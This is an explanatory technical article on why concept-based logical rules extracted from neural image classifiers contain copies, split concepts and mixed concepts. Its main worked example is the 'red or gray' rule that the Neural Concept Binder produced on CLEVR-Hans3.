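# Redundant and overlapping concepts in rule-based explanations of neural classifiers

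## What does a rule-based explanation of a neural classifier say?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph of an insect "bumble bee" or "sweat bee". In a neural classifier, the function is a network of simple numerical units arranged in layers. A training procedure adjusts the connections between the units until the network labels its training examples correctly. The trained network can be very accurate, but a person who inspects it finds only a very large set of numbers, which don't show why an input got its label.

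A rule-based explanation replaces the numbers inside a neural classifier with a short logical formula over recognizable properties. For example, large ∧ gray → class 1 means that if an object is large and gray, the network puts it in class 1. A person can compare this rule with what the network should be doing and object if the two differ. But this only works if the words in the rule accurately describe the properties they stand for, and often they describe them poorly. A program that picks out the properties may find gray several times, or find a single property that covers both red and gray objects. The rule is then too long or contains an "or" that is hard to interpret.

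For images, the usual alternative is a heat map that marks the regions that most influenced the output. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a highlighted region can contain several attributes, and the map doesn't show which of them affected the output or whether it was their presence or absence that did. If the map highlights a gray cube, the network may have responded to the shape, the color or the size. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes the advantage of concepts as showing what a model detects in an input, rather than only where in the input it detects something.

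### Concepts, literals and rules

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024), which presents a method for learning concepts from unlabeled images, takes its definition of a concept from 1960s psychology: "the label of a set of things that have something in common". The things may be whole images (parks), objects (trees) or properties of objects (the color of a bird). For a rule to use a concept, a computer has to decide whether the concept applies to each input. Rules therefore use concept symbols, each of which is either active or inactive for a given input. All the symbols available to an explanation form its concept set. With k symbols, each input is represented as a list of k zeros and ones, and rules can use only the information in that list.

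A gloss is the wording that a person or a program attaches to a concept symbol after looking at what activates it. For example, "gray" is a gloss for a concept that the program extracting the rule may represent only as symbol number 13.

A literal is a concept symbol or its negation, with ¬ for "not". A conjunction joins literals with ∧ and is true when all of them are. A disjunction joins them with ∨ and is true when at least one is, so A ∨ B means "A or B or both". Mirhaji and colleagues take their running example from insect identification, where an expert might justify the label "green metallic sweat bee" with

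green head and thorax ∧ pollen on hind legs ∧ ¬fuzzy body ∧ ¬dense hair on hind legs.

Debot and colleagues describe any conjunction by assigning each concept symbol one of three roles: positive, negative or irrelevant. With three symbols, for example, in c₁ ∧ ¬c₃ the symbol c₁ is positive, c₂ is irrelevant and c₃ is negative. So there are 3ⁿ possible conjunctions of n symbols, which is 27 for three symbols and over 14 million for fifteen. A larger concept set gives many more ways to write an explanation, but if several symbols carry the same information, much of that variety is spurious.

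An explanation can cover one prediction or a whole class. For one prediction, a conjunction is usually enough, for example "this object went to class 1 because it was large and gray". A class can have members of different kinds, so its explanation often consists of several conjunctions joined by "or", a form called disjunctive normal form. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) describes Logic Explained Networks, a family of classifiers that provide such a formula for each class. The class-level formula is a stronger claim than an explanation of one prediction, because it has to hold for inputs that nobody has looked at yet. Mirhaji and colleagues instead write their rules as an "and" of "or"s, such as (c₁ ∨ c₂) ∧ ¬c₃, where c₁ or c₂ is enough to meet the first requirement.

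### Where concept symbols come from

The most direct source of concept names is human labels. Someone decides in advance which concepts matter and marks every training image for them. Caltech-UCSD Birds, a standard dataset, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each with 312 yes/no labels for things like wing color and beak shape. *Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) used a cleaned set of 112. With human labels, each symbol comes with its gloss, but the labelling is a lot of work. Some later systems take the names from a language model instead. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes one in which GPT-3 writes concept descriptions for each class, and a second tool, CLIP-Dissect, helps to train a layer that matches image features to those descriptions.

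Clustering needs no labels. A network turns each input into an internal encoding, a list of numbers, and inputs that it treats alike get similar encodings. A clustering algorithm groups similar encodings, and each group can serve as a concept symbol. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) describe one version in their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, in which researchers cut images of a single class into segments at several resolutions, cluster the segments and treat each cluster as a concept. A person then has to work out what the clusters represent. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) names this as its main limitation, because someone must inspect the images that most activate each discovered concept, which does not scale to large numbers of concepts. The procedure also doesn't tie clusters to English words, and it can easily split one color across two clusters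 or group two colors together.

Rules can also use the network's own units as concepts. The convolutional networks common in image recognition contain filters, each of which maps how strongly a pattern occurs at each place in the image. A threshold then marks each place as on or off. Network dissection, which Lee and colleagues call arguably the most prominent method of this kind, compares the thresholded map with an outline of a known concept such as a head. It divides the area the two share by the area they jointly cover, with both areas summed over the dataset. If the ratio is high enough, the filter counts as representing "head". *ERIC* (2020) uses discretized filter activations directly as the symbols of a logic program. Filters are numerous. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), whose method CoReX also builds concepts from filters, extracted more than 500 for some networks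 and considers it probable that many could be removed without seriously harming performance.

### Rules that compute the label and rules fitted afterwards

Two rules can look identical on paper and have quite different standing, depending on how the classifier works.

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps. A function g maps the input x to concepts, and a function f maps those concepts to the label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the example of predicting the severity of arthritis from concepts such as bone spurs. The input affects the prediction only through g(x), so two images with the same concept scores get the same prediction even if they differ in other ways.

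The two parts can be trained in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the human concept labels; in sequential training, it learns from g's predictions; in joint training, both parts learn at once, with a weight that trades concept accuracy against task accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* found that all three have task error comparable to that of ordinary networks, but they differ in how trustworthy their concepts are. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but performs worse, because f learns from clean labels and then must use g's noisy predictions. Sequential training removes that mismatch and also reduces leakage, where a concept score carries information about the label beyond the concept it stands for.

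A bottleneck alone does not provide a rule. Debot and colleagues note that f is often a black-box network itself, in which case we know which concepts it uses but not how it combines them. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) extracts formulas from such networks, using a criterion that picks out the most relevant concepts. Debot and colleagues instead build the rule into the classifier. A neural selector picks one conjunction from a learned rulebook, and the classifier evaluates that conjunction logically to produce the label.

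A rule can compute the output and still explain nothing. Debot and colleagues prove that a selector with three suitable rules ("always true", "every concept active", "every concept inactive") can produce any label, whatever the concepts are. Their remedy is to train for rules that resemble the concept patterns of the examples they apply to. This seems sensible, but it makes the value of the explanation depend on which rules training finds.

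The other approach starts from a trained network that wasn't designed around concepts. CME, the method of Kazhdan and colleagues, looks for functions p and q such that q(p(x)) approximates the network's output. For each concept, CME finds the hidden layer from which it can predict the concept with the least error, and p collects these predictions. The function q is a decision tree or a logistic regression trained to reproduce the network's labels from them. In experiments on dSprites, a dataset of simple black-and-white shapes, 100 images with concept labels were enough. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the degree to which the extracted model agrees with the original.

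Fidelity is agreement between a rule's outputs and the network's, so a fitted rule can have high fidelity even when the network reaches the same outputs another way. Lee and colleagues report a related worry that probes, small classifiers trained to read a concept off a hidden layer, may pick up correlations that the network never uses. Mirhaji and colleagues' system selects the best-supported rule from a list that experts wrote, and they state that the rule is "not a reconstruction of the classifier's internal decision process". Such a rule is useful to a beginner who wants to learn about bees, but much less useful to someone who wants to know what the network relies on.

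### CLEVR and CLEVR-Hans3

Checking whether a gloss is right requires images whose true properties are recorded. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) provides 100,000 computer-rendered images, originally made to test systems that answer questions about pictures. Each scene contains three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, is small or large, is made of shiny metal or matte rubber, and has one of eight colors. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object, and the dataset records the properties of every object in every scene.

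In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) used the same rendering framework to build CLEVR-Hans, a classification dataset with deliberately misleading cues. It is named after Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. The three-class version, CLEVR-Hans3, has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images per class. Images of class 1 contain a large cube and a large cylinder, those of class 2 a small sphere and a small metal cube, and those of class 3 a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere.

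In every training and validation image of class 1, the large cube is gray, while in the test images its color varies at random. Gray is a confounder, a property that accompanies the class in the training data but not in the test data. A network that has learned "large gray cube and large cylinder" fits the training images of class 1 just as well as one that has learned the intended rule. Class 2 also has a confounder (the small sphere is always metal outside the test images), and class 3 has none. A heat map does little to distinguish the two rules for class 1, because the gray covers exactly the same pixels as the cube.

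*Neural Concept Binder* also uses a simpler variant with one object per image. Its class rules are large gray cube, small metal cube and large blue sphere. In this variant, gray is part of the definition of class 1, so a network that relies on gray there is not making a mistake.

### Copies, split concepts and mixed concepts

Suppose a program has learned six concept symbols from CLEVR-like objects. The table lists six objects, with a 1 under each symbol that the object activates.

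| Object | L | G1 | G2 | P1 | P2 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large gray cube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| small gray sphere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| small red cube | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| large purple cube | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| small purple sphere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| large blue sphere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L is what one would hope for: it is active on the large objects and on nothing else.

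G1 and G2 are copies, meaning concept symbols that are active on nearly the same inputs (here, exactly the same) and so carry the same information. Only the large gray cube satisfies L ∧ G1, and the same is true of L ∧ G2 and L ∧ G1 ∧ G2. Copies lengthen a conjunction, and a reader can easily mistake the extra literal for an extra requirement. Either copy is redundant, meaning that removing it changes nothing, as long as the other stays. Removing both would drop gray from the rule. When copies are imperfect, the longer conjunction is slightly stricter, because it rejects any object that activates only one of them.

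P1 and P2 form a split concept, one property divided among several symbols that are never active together. Neither symbol alone means "purple", and P1 ∧ P2 is never true. If a network puts all purple objects in one class, the rule for that class must be P1 ∨ P2, and a method that writes only conjunctions needs two rules where a person would give one. In this table the division happens to follow shape, so someone who saw only these six objects might well interpret P1 as "purple cube".

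M is a mixed concept, meaning one symbol that covers properties people tell apart, in this case red and gray. The formula L ∧ M contains no ∨. The "or" appears only when someone puts the formula into words as "large and (red or gray)", so a program that simplifies formulas has no "or" to simplify. Among these six objects, L ∧ M picks out only the large gray cube, as L ∧ G1 does, but only because the table has no large red object. If it had one, the two rules would give different results. M also overlaps with G1 and G2, since some objects activate both M and one of them.

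Mixed concepts also occur outside clustering. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, use the standard term "polysemantic" for single neurons that respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated things. Lee and colleagues survey extensions of network dissection, including one that matches filters better by allowing compound descriptions, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

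### From one color to eight yes/no concepts

Some of the trouble begins before any learning, when every concept is defined as yes or no. Each object in CLEVR has exactly one of eight colors, but most concept-based methods cannot treat color as a single concept with eight values. They need eight separate concepts, such as "is red" and "is gray". Kazhdan and colleagues object that this conversion, called binarization, no longer enforces that the values exclude each other. In their example, "shape" becomes "is square" and "is circle", and a single input can then be classified as both. CME avoids the problem by predicting many-valued concepts directly.

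Eight yes/no symbols, one for each color, have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, but only eight of those describe a possible color. Encoding all four CLEVR properties this way gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns for only 96 kinds of object. Concept predictors can assign substantial probability to the impossible patterns. The bottleneck encoders that Debot and colleagues describe give each concept an independent probability. If such an encoder gives a badly lit object a probability of 0.5 for red and 0.5 for gray, it also gives a probability of 0.25 that the object is both red and gray.

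Treating colors as eight separate symbols also prevents a program from simplifying some rules. Because an object has only one color, gray ∧ ¬red is equivalent to gray, and red ∧ gray can never hold. To make these simplifications, the program needs a domain constraint, a fact about which combinations of concepts can occur. For CLEVR's colors, the constraint consists of one clause requiring at least one color and 28 clauses that each forbid a pair.

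With human labels, one can write those clauses down directly. Writing them for learned symbols is harder, because the constraint holds between colors, not between symbols. In the table, G1, G2 and M all have glosses that name colors, and all three are active on the large gray cube without contradiction. Declaring the color symbols mutually exclusive would rule out every gray object.

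## How did an explanation come to say "red or gray"?

The phrase comes from an experiment in *Neural Concept Binder*. The researchers trained a classifier on images of CLEVR objects and then worked out, for each class, which concept symbols had contributed most to its output. For the class of large gray cubes they obtained

C4 ∧ H5 ∧ K5 ∧ O13 ∧ P6.

People inspected example objects and turned this into Gray1 ∧ (Red ∨ Gray2) ∧ Large ∧ Gray3 ∧ Gray4, with the summary "a large gray object". Gray appears four times, red appears once although no object in the class is red, and "cube" is missing. To explain these oddities, we follow the system from the image to the symbols and from the symbols to the rule. The system has the same name as the paper and is usually abbreviated NCB.

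### From an image to concept symbols

NCB learns its concepts from unlabeled images in two stages. The first stage trains an encoder called SysBinder, which Singh, Kim and Ahn introduced in *Neural Systematic Binder* (2022). SysBinder represents an image as a set of slots, each a list of numbers that should describe one object. At every location in the image, the attention weights of all slots add up to one, so a location that counts heavily towards one slot counts little towards the others.

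SysBinder then divides each slot into blocks of equal size. Each block is meant to describe one factor of the object, a property such as color that can take several values. Each block has its own small update network and its own set of learned prototype vectors. After every update, SysBinder replaces the block with a weighted mixture of those prototypes. This restriction helps the blocks specialize. When Singh and colleagues removed it, the model still separated the objects but separated their factors much less well.

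A decoder tries to rebuild the image from the blocks, and training reduces the reconstruction error. This objective doesn't refer to color or size, so any correspondence between blocks and properties people recognize has to emerge by itself. Singh and colleagues wanted each block to represent at most one factor and each factor to be fully contained in one block. They report much better results than earlier methods but concede that the absolute performance is "still far from perfect".

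For CLEVR images, NCB uses 16 blocks per slot. CLEVR objects vary in only five ways (shape, color, size, material and position), so at least eleven blocks are spare. The spare blocks are meant to help separate these factors. On CLEVR-Easy, a simpler dataset with three factors, Singh and colleagues found that four blocks separated the factors poorly, while eight and sixteen did better.

At this point an object is still a list of 2,048 continuous numbers. The second stage turns these numbers into concept symbols by clustering. NCB encodes images that contain a single object and keeps the slot with the highest attention value. In 99.45% of 2,000 test images, that slot held the object. NCB then clusters the encodings of each block separately with the HDBSCAN algorithm.

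HDBSCAN finds dense groups of encodings separated by sparse regions, without being given the number of groups. But the researchers had to choose two settings, the smallest group that counts as a cluster and the number of neighbors required for a region to count as dense. They tried nine values for each, from 5 to 100, and kept the combination that scored best on a measure of how dense and well separated the clusters are. As with other clustering methods, the clusters need not match color words. Red and gray encodings that lie close together can share a cluster, and purple encodings that form two dense groups are split into two clusters.

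For every cluster, NCB stores the average encoding and some typical members, each tagged with the cluster's number. To describe a new object, it compares each block of the object's encoding with the entries stored for that block and takes the cluster number of the nearest one. H5, for example, means cluster 5 of block H. Every object activates exactly one symbol per block, 16 in total. Even an encoding that resembles none of the stored entries gets the symbol of the nearest one.

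The symbols preserve most of the information about the objects. Decision trees trained on 2,000 examples to predict shape, color, size and material from the symbols averaged 97.3% accuracy, compared with 98.9% for trees that used the continuous encodings. With 20 examples, the trees that used symbols were more accurate, at 88.6% against 79.1%. But these figures are for all the symbols together, and a tree can recover "gray" from a combination of several symbols even if none of them means exactly gray.

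### From concept symbols to a rule

The classifier that uses these symbols is a set transformer, a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. That suits images, since the objects in a scene have no natural order. For each object, the network receives a list with a 1 for every active concept symbol and a 0 for every inactive one. On the version of CLEVR-Hans3 whose classes depend on a single object, it reached a test accuracy above 95%.

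The set transformer contains no rules. The researchers derived them afterwards from attributions, following a procedure from Stammer and colleagues. The attribution method is called integrated gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes as one input changes. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the gradient along the way. For concept symbol j the score is

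IGⱼ(z) = (zⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g(b + α(z − b))/∂zⱼ dα,

where g is the network's output for the class, z is the actual input, b is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

Stammer and colleagues use a baseline of all zeros, as if no concept symbol were active. An inactive symbol has zⱼ = 0 and bⱼ = 0, so its score is always zero, however much the network depends on its absence. If the network puts an object in class 1 partly because no symbol for "sphere" is active, the method cannot show this. Rules extracted this way therefore never contain a ¬.

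Getting from the scores to a rule takes five more steps:

1. Drop the negative scores and normalize the rest. (The formula that Stammer and colleagues print takes a minimum with zero, which would keep the negative scores, but their text makes clear that they mean to keep the positive ones.)
2. Add up each symbol's scores over all images of the class.
3. Normalize the sums within each block.
4. Keep every symbol whose normalized value is above 0.25, and join the survivors with ∧.
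5. Have a person look at example objects for each surviving symbol and write a gloss.

*Neural Concept Binder* gives no formula for the third step, but it probably divides each symbol's sum by the total for its block. A symbol can then enter the rule by dominating a block that hardly affects the output. A block that strongly affects the output can also drop out of the rule if its importance is spread evenly over five clusters, with 20% each. A split concept could disappear this way. If it were split into only two clusters with 50% each, both would pass, and the procedure would join them with ∧ even though no object can activate both. This didn't happen in the published rules, which contain at most one symbol per block.

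The ∧ also needs care because integrated gradients can give an "and" and an "or" the same scores. Consider a classifier with two concept symbols, a and b, both active. If the output is g = ab, both are needed. If it is g = a + b − ab, either one is enough. On the path from the baseline, both inputs equal α, so the gradient with respect to a is α in the first case and 1 − α in the second. Both average to ½, and by symmetry b also gets ½. The procedure would therefore write a ∧ b in both cases.

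C4 ∧ H5 ∧ K5 ∧ O13 ∧ P6 is therefore best read as a list of five symbols with high scores. The paper reports no test of whether the model assigns every object that activates all five to class 1, or whether three of them would be enough. The rules also come from one of three models trained from different random starting points. Another model would have its own clusters, which might not combine red with gray.

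### The three rules and their glosses

These are the rules for all three classes.

| Class | Concept symbols | Gloss | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gray cube | C4 ∧ H5 ∧ K5 ∧ O13 ∧ P6 | Gray1 ∧ (Red ∨ Gray2) ∧ Large ∧ Gray3 ∧ Gray4 | "A large gray object" |
| Small metal cube | B4 ∧ D4 ∧ H1 ∧ I1 ∧ K1 | Cube ∧ Small1 ∧ Small2 ∧ Small3 ∧ Small4 | "A small cube" |
| Large blue sphere | B1 ∧ C7 ∧ H4 ∧ O1 ∧ P2 | Sphere ∧ Blue1 ∧ Blue2 ∧ (Small ∨ Blue3) ∧ (Blue4 ∨ Green ∨ Purple) | "A blue sphere" |

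The letters stand for blocks and have nothing to do with symbols such as P1 and P2 in the earlier example of six objects.

The second column contains no ∨. The "or" in "red or gray" comes from the gloss of H5, a mixed concept: someone looked at objects that activate H5 and saw red ones and gray ones. The extraction procedure had only a single score for H5, so it never considered "red" and "gray" as alternatives or found that the network accepts either.

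Sorting the glosses by block shows more of the structure.

| Block | Large gray cube | Small metal cube | Large blue sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | | Cube | Sphere |
| C | Gray | | Blue |
| D | | Small | |
| H | Red or gray | Small | Blue |
| I | | Small | |
| K | Large | Small | |
| O | Gray | | Small or blue |
| P | Gray | | Blue, green or purple |

Block B looks like a shape block, C like a color block and K like a size block, as Singh and colleagues intended. Elsewhere the encoder did not keep each factor in one block or limit each block to one factor. Gray appears in four blocks and small in five, and blocks H and O each have symbols for both colors and sizes. P2 is a milder case. It covers three colors, but block P may still be purely a color block whose clusters are too coarse.

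The glosses for block H also can't all be exact, because an object activates only one symbol per block. If H1 were active on all small objects and H5 on all red or gray ones, a small gray object would activate both. So at least one of the two glosses is too broad. Perhaps H5 covers only large red and large gray objects, in which case it also carries information about size, and K5 adds less to the rule than it seems to. Or perhaps small gray objects activate H5, and H1 covers small objects of certain other colors. The same problem arises in block O, where O13 is "gray" and O1 is "small or blue". A gloss describes what the inspected examples had in common, but it doesn't determine which other objects belong to the cluster.

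### Why "cube" and "metal" are missing

Each rule leaves out one of the three properties that define its class: "cube" in the first, "metal" in the second and "large" in the third. This is probably because the classifier only has to tell three classes apart. As long as the images contain no other objects, "large and gray" is enough to identify class 1, whatever the shape, because the objects of class 2 are small and those of class 3 are blue. Likewise, "small" is enough for class 2, whatever the material, and "sphere" is enough for class 3, whatever the size.

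This explains why the rules can omit some properties, but not why they include the others. "Cube" is unnecessary for class 2 and "blue" is unnecessary for class 3, yet both appear. The rule for class 1 could also omit "gray", since "large cube" identifies the class equally well. So the rules are neither the full class definitions nor the shortest conditions that would separate the classes.

Another possible reason is that the concept set has no suitable symbol. We can rule this out for "cube" and "large", because B4 has the gloss "cube" and K5 has the gloss "large". "Metal" is less clear, since no gloss mentions a material. But the decision trees averaged 97.3% over four properties, which requires about 89% on material even if they predicted the other three perfectly. So across the three trained models, the symbols contained information about material, though it may have been spread over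 several symbols.

The cube symbol may be missing from the rule for class 1 because it had no effect, because its score was negative, or because its score was positive but the normalization and the threshold removed it. The rule therefore doesn't show whether the network ignores shape when it recognizes class 1. This matters for objects outside the three classes. A network that ignores shape here will put a large gray cylinder in class 1, but one that uses shape may not.

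### Simplifying "gray and (red or gray)"

The absorption law of propositional logic states that A ∧ (A ∨ B) = A. If A is true, both sides are true, and if A is false, both sides are false, so B makes no difference. With A for "gray" and B for "red":

Gray ∧ (Red ∨ Gray) = Gray.

An object that is gray, and also "red or gray", is gray. Repeated terms drop out because Gray ∧ Gray = Gray. The first rule therefore reduces to Large ∧ Gray, and the second to Cube ∧ Small. In the third, "small or blue" and "blue, green or purple" are redundant given "blue", which leaves Sphere ∧ Blue. These results match the paper's summaries exactly. The simplification doesn't depend on the domain constraint that an object has only one color.

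As a description of objects, the rule for class 1 is clear. Despite the "or", red objects don't qualify, because three of the other four literals require gray.

But the law applies to the words, and it treats Gray1 to Gray4 as one property, which is reasonable if the glosses are right. The network receives C4, H5, O13 and P6 as four separate inputs, so C4 ∧ H5 has no repeated part for the law to remove. Dropping H5 from the formula over symbols is safe only if every object that activates the other four also activates H5, which one could check by counting objects in the data.

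Even a perfect result from that count would not show how much the network uses H5. Suppose two networks both classify the training images correctly. The first gives most of its weight to K5 and H5, and very little to C4, O13 and P6. The second gives most of its weight to K5 and C4, and very little to H5. Since the procedure normalizes scores within each block, both networks could produce the same five-symbol rule. But given a large red cube that activates K5 and H5 but none of the purely gray symbols, the first network may well predict class 1, while the second would be much less likely to.

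Training on the three classes would do little to prevent the first kind of network. Large objects in the training images are either gray or blue, so treating large red objects like large gray ones never causes an error that training could correct. The published table lists the symbols that passed the threshold but not their scores, so we can't tell from it which kind of network the researchers had. *Neural Concept Binder* also describes ways to swap a block's content and to switch off symbols for gray, but it reports no result specific to H5.

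### How many concepts NCB finds

If every symbol matched one human property, 15 symbols would cover the shapes, colors, sizes and materials in CLEVR, but NCB finds many more. Most blocks contain at most 50 concepts in the 16-block models for CLEVR, and at most 20 in the 8-block models for CLEVR-Easy. A few blocks in both sets of models have far more. On inspection, some of these outliers contained no useful information and others encoded position. Position varies continuously, so it has no natural clusters, and HDBSCAN divides it more or less arbitrarily.

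*Neural Concept Binder* also shows examples from two blocks of a model for CLEVR-Easy. Block 8 appears to encode color and contains two clusters for purple (numbers 9 and 10) and one ambiguous cluster (number 8). It is not the block H of the rules, whose block letters run up to P, which fits a model with 16 blocks. The other block has three clusters for shapes and one ambiguous cluster. So redundant and ambiguous clusters occur even on a dataset in which all objects are large and metallic and only shape, color and position vary.

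The researchers expected some of this repetition. They remark that because HDBSCAN makes no assumption about the number of clusters, several clusters may represent a single property "such as 'gray'". This explains only one kind of repetition. Several gray clusters within one block would form a split concept, and no object could activate two of them. The four grays in the rule for class 1 are in four different blocks, and a single gray object can activate them all. They look like copies, or near copies if H5 also covers red. HDBSCAN can't have caused this, because it processes each block separately. The information about gray was already in several blocks when the clustering began. Merging clusters within a block, which NCB allows, would fix the two purples but leave the four grays unchanged.

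The extra symbols may also help. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the digits of Sudoku puzzles with CLEVR objects, so that a program could solve a puzzle only if it identified every object correctly. On CLEVR-Easy, with ten example images per digit, the program solved 63% of puzzles using NCB's concepts and 44% using an encoder trained with human labels. The researchers suggest that a somewhat oversized concept set reduces the effect of single errors. This makes sense, because if one gray symbol fails, another may still be correct. But the evidence is weak. NCB's result varied between models with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, and on the full CLEVR objects the program solved 38% of puzzles with NCB and 78% with the labeled encoder.

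### Work since 2024

Two papers from 2026 are relevant to the system, though neither re-examines its rules. In *LinSlot*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) argue that the encoder design NCB shares with SysBinder, which divides every object uniformly into blocks, may limit the quality of what the blocks learn. They tested SysBinder by exchanging blocks between two objects and checking whether the intended property changed. On CLEVR-Hard, in which all five factors vary, even their best SysBinder model had trouble with size. This is consistent with the rules above, in which "small" is spread over five blocks, although they tested a different model trained on different images.

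Gandhi and colleagues' method first finds the objects and then lets the blocks compete for the information in each object's slot. On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, it came closer than SysBinder to both of Singh and colleagues' aims, which were to keep each block to one factor and each factor in one block. In one set of experiments, the full method scored 0.97 out of 1 on the first aim but only 0.73 on the second. If NCB used such an encoder, it would probably have fewer blocks like H, which mix color with size, but copies of gray could easily remain across blocks. This is a guess, since Gandhi and colleagues don't extract discrete symbols or rules.

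In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) argue that unsupervised methods often fail to produce concepts that people recognize, so they label a small share of the training images. Their system has a separate output for each property and picks one value from it, such as color = red. Each object gets exactly one color, and every symbol has a set meaning from the start, so a formula cannot contain four symbols for gray and another for "red or gray".

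However, the system can still confuse the colors. With labels for 1% of 70,000 images, it predicted size correctly 88% of the time but color only 22% of the time. Color accuracy rose to 79% with 15% of the labels and 91% with all of them. Tiwari and colleagues also gave the predicted symbols to a program that searches for rules, to see whether it could find the rule for class 3 in the original CLEVR-Hans3, "large blue sphere and small yellow sphere". With 1% of the labels the program ran out of time, and the task became solvable only at about 25%. With 1% of the labels, a symbol named "gray" would also be active on many objects that are not gray. It would in effect be a mixed concept too, but its name would hide this, whereas readers can at least see from the gloss "red or gray" that H5 is ambiguous.

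## When is the "or" true of the network, and when does it come from the concept set?

Suppose a program explains a classifier of CLEVR objects with the rule large ∧ (red ∨ gray) → class 1. The rule may contain "red or gray" because the network assigns both large red objects and large gray objects to class 1. This is the obvious reading, but there are three other possible reasons.

| Origin of the "or" | What happened | Evidence that would show it |
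|---|---|---|
| The network's behavior | The network puts large red and large gray objects in the same class. | The output stays the same when two objects differ only in being red or gray. |
| A mixed concept | One symbol is active on both red and gray objects, so its gloss has to name both. | The formula over symbols contains no ∨, and human color labels divide the symbol's members into two groups. |
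| A split concept | Several symbols share one property between them, such as two clusters for purple. | The symbols are never active together, and one human label covers them all. |
| The search for a rule | A program added a term because the term raised the rule's score. | The term accounts for few inputs that the other terms miss, and the score hardly drops without it. |

Several of these can be true at once. If a classifier receives only concept symbols and none of them separates red from gray, it has to treat the two colors alike, so the "or" comes from a flaw in the concept set and is also true of the network. Usually, though, other symbols also carry information about color, as they did alongside H5, and the classifier can use them to separate colors that one symbol mixes.

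### Describing a neuron with a formula

Much of the evidence about where an "or" comes from concerns single neurons. Network dissection gives each neuron the one human label that fits it best. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) searches for a formula instead, because a neuron may respond to something that no single label describes.

Their main experiment covered the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that had learned to tell apart scenes such as kitchens and airports. The concept set consisted of 1,105 human labels for scenes, objects, parts and colors, with the pixels that each label applies to. The method has four steps:

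1. Run the network on the labeled images and enlarge each neuron's activation map to the size of the image.
2. Choose a threshold that the neuron exceeds on only 0.5% of all pixels. The neuron "fires" on those pixels.
3. Score each label with the ratio that network dissection uses, shared area divided by jointly covered area, which is called intersection over union (IoU).
4. Keep the ten best labels, extend each of them with every other label using AND, OR and NOT, and keep the ten best formulas. Repeat this up to a maximum length.

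The fourth step is a beam search. It is much faster than trying every formula, but it can miss a good formula if the shorter formulas it is built from score badly.

The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten labels. One neuron's single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-label formula includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, excludes football fields and railings, and has an IoU of 0.17. So the neuron seems to respond to sports fields in general, and the "or"s join the names of different kinds of sports field. This resembles a split concept, except that the human labels divide the property.

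Even 0.099 is a low score, because only about a tenth of the pixels that satisfy the formula or make the neuron fire do both.

### Why the score rewards an extra "or"

To see how terms get into a formula, suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels, including 60 of the 80 gray pixels in the images and 30 of the 50 red ones. For "gray", the intersection is 60 pixels and the union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.50.

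| Formula | Pixels it covers | Hits | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 80 | 60 | 60/120 = 0.50 |
| gray OR red | 130 | 90 | 90/140 = 0.64 |
| gray OR synonym | 86 | 65 | 65/121 = 0.54 |

Adding "red" raises the score a lot, as it should if the neuron responds to both colors. The last row adds a near-synonym of gray, such as "silver-gray", which covers 84 pixels, 78 of them already covered by "gray". The neuron fires on five of the other six, which is enough to raise the score to 0.54, so the search keeps the second term even though a person would call it redundant.

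The same calculation works for any "or". Let I be the number of hits and U the number of pixels in the union. A new term that adds h hits and m misses changes the score from I/U to (I + h)/(U + m). The new hits don't change U, because U already includes every pixel on which the neuron fires. So the score rises whenever h/m is greater than the current IoU.

When the IoU is low, this is easy to achieve. At 0.059, the average for single labels, one new hit makes up for 16 new misses. A label unrelated to the neuron would still fail, since the neuron fires on only one pixel in 200. But a label is good enough if the neuron fires about twelve times as often on its pixels as it does overall, and with over a thousand labels to choose from, the search will probably find one.

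La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially, and they recommend looking at several measures together. Detection accuracy is the share of the formula's pixels on which the neuron fires. Activation coverage is the share of the neuron's firing pixels that the formula covers. In the example, "gray" has an accuracy of 0.75 and a coverage of 0.60. Adding "red" lowers the accuracy slightly, to 0.69, but raises the coverage much more, to 0.90. Adding the synonym raises both measures a little, to 0.76 and 0.65, so neither measure shows that the synonym is redundant.

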